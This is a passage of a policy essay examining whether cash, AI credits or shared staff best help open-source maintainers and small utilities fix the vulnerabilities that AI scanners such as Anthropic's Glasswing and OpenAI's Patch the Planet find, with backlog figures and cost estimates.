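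An experiment could show what attackers would have done without closed models, which can't be learned from records. AISI or CAISI could build copies of the networks that attackers broke into and rerun the attacks, first with the best closed models, then with the open-weight models available at the time, and finally with moderately skilled people using ordinary hacking tools. If the open-weight models succeeded in nine attacks out of ten, closed developers' lead would explain little of the loss, and the case for charging them would have to rest mainly on their ability to pay or on how much their research had helped open-weight developers. If only the closed models succeeded, there would be a much stronger case for charging their developers because they contributed to the loss.

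## Whether money is what defenders lack

Whoever pays, the money makes people safer only if defenders can turn it into working protection. A volunteer may have no time to review fixes, and a water utility may be unable to switch off its pumps to install a fix. If defenders mainly lack skilled people, time or permission to interrupt a service, credits won't help much, and even cash may buy less than donors expect.

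### From report to installed fix

In spring 2026, Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a free cryptography library used in billions of devices. Anthropic said an attacker could have used the flaw to forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

Someone then had to reproduce the problem, check that no fix already existed and judge how serious it was. The library's maintainers agreed, then wrote, tested and released a fix. But wolfSSL mostly runs inside other companies' products, so each manufacturer has to put the new version into its own software. Each customer then has to install that update, perhaps on a machine that can't be shut down during the day.

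Work can pile up at any of these steps. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to a version people use. Attackers can exploit the delay before users get a fix, as the tests on Firefox showed.

The slowest step limits the whole process. Suppose a project can check 50 reports a month, write 20 fixes, and review and release 30. It will finish 20 fixes a month. If credits double the number of reports, the project will still finish 20, and its queue will grow. An AI that writes good fixes would raise the total to 30, and after that only more reviewers would help.

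### What happened to 37,966 possible flaws

Anthropic's scans of open-source software for Project Glasswing have produced a very long queue. Anthropic (2026) published these counts for November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| **Possible flaws found** | 37,966 |
| **Reviewed by outside security firms** | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed as real** | 6,009 |
| **Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects** | 5,087 |
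| **Acknowledged by maintainers** | 3,635 |
| **Fixed in released software** | 629 |

Outside firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reported findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, and some of those will be false alarms. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 findings beyond the 1,862. Some of these were already known, but Anthropic says it has many real flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report, and it calls human review "the rate limiting step".

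Money could probably speed up the review of findings. If a reviewer needs four hours per finding at $150 an hour, checking the remaining 31,590 would cost about $19 million. But maintainers would then receive many thousands more reports, and they have so far released fixes for about 12% of the ones they already have.

That 12% will probably rise, because many of the reports are recent. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, though that average leaves out flaws not yet patched. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, business customers using Anthropic's code scanner patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

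VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them added between early September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that 217 is the number of findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The figure of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

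On that broader measure, the September total was 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers therefore released 208 more fixes in about two months, a much better record than 15, but Anthropic still added about 57 findings for each of those fixes.

VulnCheck also argues that other people find flaws first when Anthropic is slow to report them, citing a rise in duplicates from 2 to 1,670. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second record of the same bug among its own findings. Garrity's earlier article has better evidence of delay. It reports that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic told them.

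Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to having to take the findings on trust (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The ledger partly addresses this objection because it contains a digital fingerprint of each finding. Once Anthropic publishes the details, readers can check them against the fingerprint to see whether the finding has been changed, but not whether the flaw matters.

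### The cost of a false alarm

Daniel Stenberg is the lead maintainer of curl, a free program that many devices use to transfer data. He received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 covered by his November update, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. The other nine were still waiting for an assessment, according to VulnCheck.

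At three hours each, the 25 completed reports would have taken almost two working weeks to assess, and they identified six minor flaws. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

Curl may be an unusually hard case because many people have already searched it for flaws, and those that remain are likely to be minor. But its experience is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for the share of findings that are real. That figure covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes bugs that were already known or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

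Maintainers also can't rely on Claude's severity ratings to decide what to read first. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects vulnerability findings without human review, through a service called OSS Scanner. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) argues that reports from AI models have gone from mostly worthless to high quality. Garrity objects that the service makes maintainers check the findings. Projects have to ask for it, though, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends it only to those that can already keep up with verified serious reports. The offer seems reasonable for a well-staffed project, but it does not help one that is already behind.

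The burden is smaller when a project has a threat model, which is a written account of what attackers might try and which behaviour the project considers a flaw. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* found that scans that used a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less and gave maintainers fewer irrelevant findings to read. Somebody who knows the project well can write one in a few days, so it's a good use for a small cash grant.

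### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026 to give maintainers engineers' help as well as security findings. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that models produce many false positives. Trail of Bits engineers therefore check every security finding before a maintainer sees it, then help write the fix.

*Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits (2026)) reports that in the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues (public reports of a problem). By June 22, projects had accepted 37 of the changes and were still considering 27, and they had fixed 19 of the issues while 32 remained open. The totals leave out most private reports and include some tests and new features that didn't fix a flaw. In the quickest case, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web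 programs, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours.

A later running total in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covers 72 codebases and 2,055 issues.

| Status | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Still waiting for a patch** | 1,376 | 67% |
| **Patch written, waiting for approval** | 207 | 10% |
| **Patch accepted** | 472 | 23% |

Maintainers have accepted 70% of the patches written so far, which suggests that they can handle well-prepared fixes and that the main shortage is of people to write them. One maintainer said the findings "came with working patches that only needed minor tweaks". The programme's 23% isn't directly comparable with Glasswing's 12%, since its maintainers apply to join and presumably have some time to take part.

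Each selected project gets a week of an engineer's time. If a specialist consultant costs $20,000 a week, 72 weeks would cost $1.44 million, or about $3,000 per accepted patch. That looks like good value, even though some patches will be for minor problems and some projects probably took longer than a week.

### What it would cost to secure open-source software

Estimates of the total cost differ enormously, partly because they cover different work.

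| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bradley and Sastry** | $100 million | Translating 100 million lines into a safer language |
| **Easterly** | $1 billion | Mapping and testing a billion lines, securing the riskiest, and paying maintainers |
| **Brundage** | $1.4 billion | AI and human work on open-source code until the end of 2027 |
| **An informal model** | $1.9 billion (median) | Using AI to find and fix most flaws in open-source software |

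The informal model, which predates Mythos, has a 90% range from about $31 million to $168 billion. Its mean is about $140 billion, more than 70 times the median, because a small share of its simulated outcomes are extremely expensive. The range is too wide for a legislature to use in deciding how much to raise.

The model assumes that the work needs a more expensive AI than the cheapest available and that projects still have human maintainers, who review fixes at human speed. But it leaves out the cost of human supervisors and reviewers, project setup, and testing. It also omits flaws that appear only when several programs interact. Its author therefore thinks the estimate is too low.

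A project from November suggests that the computing may be fairly cheap. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an AI system that found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote a patch for each, using $1.2 million of model time. The kernel has more than 30 million lines of code. If the system covered all of them, it cost about 4 cents a line, and at that rate one pass over the billion lines in Easterly's plan would cost about $40 million. The system looked for only one kind of flaw, so finding other kinds may take more passes, which would add to the cost. Most of a $1 billion budget could still pay for people.

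### When AI writes the fix too

OpenAI's Linux project is also the best evidence that the labour shortage may ease. Each of the 948 flaws would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The system checked that each flaw was real before writing a patch, at a cost of about $1,280 per flaw (Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*). An engineer paid $100 an hour would have to do the same work in about 13 hours per flaw to match that cost.

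Maintainers can sometimes keep up with this volume. OpenAI reports that the kernel's maintainers are patching the flaws quickly. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI-assisted search, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. It checks each flaw and includes evidence the maintainer can reproduce. Projects have fixed 80% of the reported flaws.

AI is taking over some of the testing too. During Patch the Planet's first week, a model took less than a day to build a set of automated tests that would have taken a specialist two to three weeks. Trail of Bits has since released tools that let AI agents write patches and check whether a patch breaks anything else.

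The Linux kernel has many developers whose employers pay them to work on it, while a small library may have one volunteer. Patch the Planet's engineers have some of the best models available, yet two thirds of their issues are still waiting for a patch. That backlog would be much smaller if AI could already do the whole job.

Projects also need people they can trust to approve changes. In 2024, an engineer discovered that a co-maintainer of XZ Utils, a free compression program, had hidden a back door in it. That person had spent more than two years helping an overworked volunteer in order to become co-maintainer. A project that receives a grant and quickly appoints new reviewers takes a similar risk.

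Some fixes need many organisations to act together. OpenAI's October *Patch the Planet* update describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, the web programming language. Maintainers led the fixes while security companies prepared protections for websites before the flaws became public. AI found one of the flaws, but people still had to agree on when to release the fixes and whom to warn first.

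Approving and installing patches will probably still be slow long after writing them has become fast. Donors should therefore be wary of long commitments to fund patch writing, and more willing to fund reviewers for several years.

### When installing a fix stops the pumps

The US standards agency NIST warns in its guide to industrial security that operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. A utility may also need the manufacturer to confirm that an update works with its equipment. A small waterworks might be able to stop a pump for a few hours at night if its storage tank is full. Otherwise, it has to keep the pump running while it installs the update, or warn its customers.

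Waiting to install an update is sometimes sensible. The faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 shows the risk of installing something untested, and an outage does more harm at a hospital or waterworks than at most offices. But money can shorten the wait. A utility that can afford a spare controller can set it up and test it in advance, then swap it in within an hour or so.

Many utilities have security problems that a software patch can't fix. In 2023, attackers took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA said the attackers had probably got into such devices because they were exposed to the internet and had default passwords. Changing a password costs almost nothing, but somebody has to know the controller is there.

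### A budget for one small water utility

Suppose a utility with 2,000 customers has $40,000 to spend on security. It has a part-time IT worker and six pump controllers connected to cellular modems, two of which are too old to receive updates. All the prices in this budget are assumptions.

| Item | What it buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Model use** | 100 million tokens at $5 per million | $500 |
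| **Engineer's time** | 160 hours at $125 | $20,000 |
| **Equipment** | Two controllers at $6,000 installed, and six secure gateways at $1,250 | $19,500 |
| **Total** | | $40,000 |

The engineer lists every connected machine, takes the controllers off the open internet, changes the passwords, tests the backups and oversees the replacement of the two old controllers at night. The model reads manuals and settings, points out mistakes and drafts instructions for the staff.

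If a donor gave the utility $40,000 of credits instead, the utility could use only $500 of them on this plan. Better models would make the credits more useful, but even if they halved the engineer's hours, the utility would save only $10,000, a quarter of the budget, and somebody would still have to visit the pumps.

If the utility has only $5,000, it should spend it all on the engineer. Forty hours is probably enough to take six controllers off the internet and change their passwords, which would remove the weakness that attackers looked for in the summer of 2026.

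The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Paying for 160 hours of an engineer's time at each would cost $1 billion, as much as OpenAI's whole commitment, and the work would occupy 4,000 engineers for a year. Few people know both security and how to run a pump station. If every utility received the cash at once, much of it might go towards raising their wages.

Sharing those people would help. The National Rural Water Association already has "circuit riders", technicians who travel between small utilities to help with leaks and treatment. A security engineer could travel between utilities too, and would work faster at the tenth than at the first because many utilities have similar equipment.

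### Which help suits which defender

Help could come as cash, credits, shared staff or a managed service, in which a state or an outside company runs security tools for many organisations.

| Defender | What it is most short of | Most useful help |
|---|---|---|
| **Small volunteer project** | People to check and fix flaws | Visiting engineers who bring patches, then cash for maintainers |
| **Large project with paid developers** | Computing for scans and tests | Credits |
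| **Hospital with an IT department** | Time to test and install updates | Credits, plus cash for spare equipment and night work |
| **Small water utility** | An engineer on site and newer equipment | Shared staff and cash |
| **Town office** | Someone to watch for intruders | A managed service |

Money helps least when the shortage is of one particular person's time. A $20,000 grant won't give a maintainer with a full-time job more time for reviewing unless their employer agrees to shorter hours. Steady pay over several years might persuade the maintainer to leave that job, or give the project time to train a second reviewer it trusts. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wants donors to support organisations that already help maintainers, such as the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund. That would spare each project from managing its own grant.

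A managed service suits towns because the work is similar everywhere and each town needs only a fraction of an analyst's time. It is less suitable for pump controllers, which differ from site to site and sometimes need someone to work on them in person.

Donors can find out what each defender needs by offering a choice. An AI developer could offer recipients either $100,000 of credits or $20,000 in cash. A hospital with its own security engineers would probably take the credits, while a town with one IT worker would take the cash. The cash would cost the developer more than credits the town let expire, but the town could use it to hire an engineer for a few weeks.
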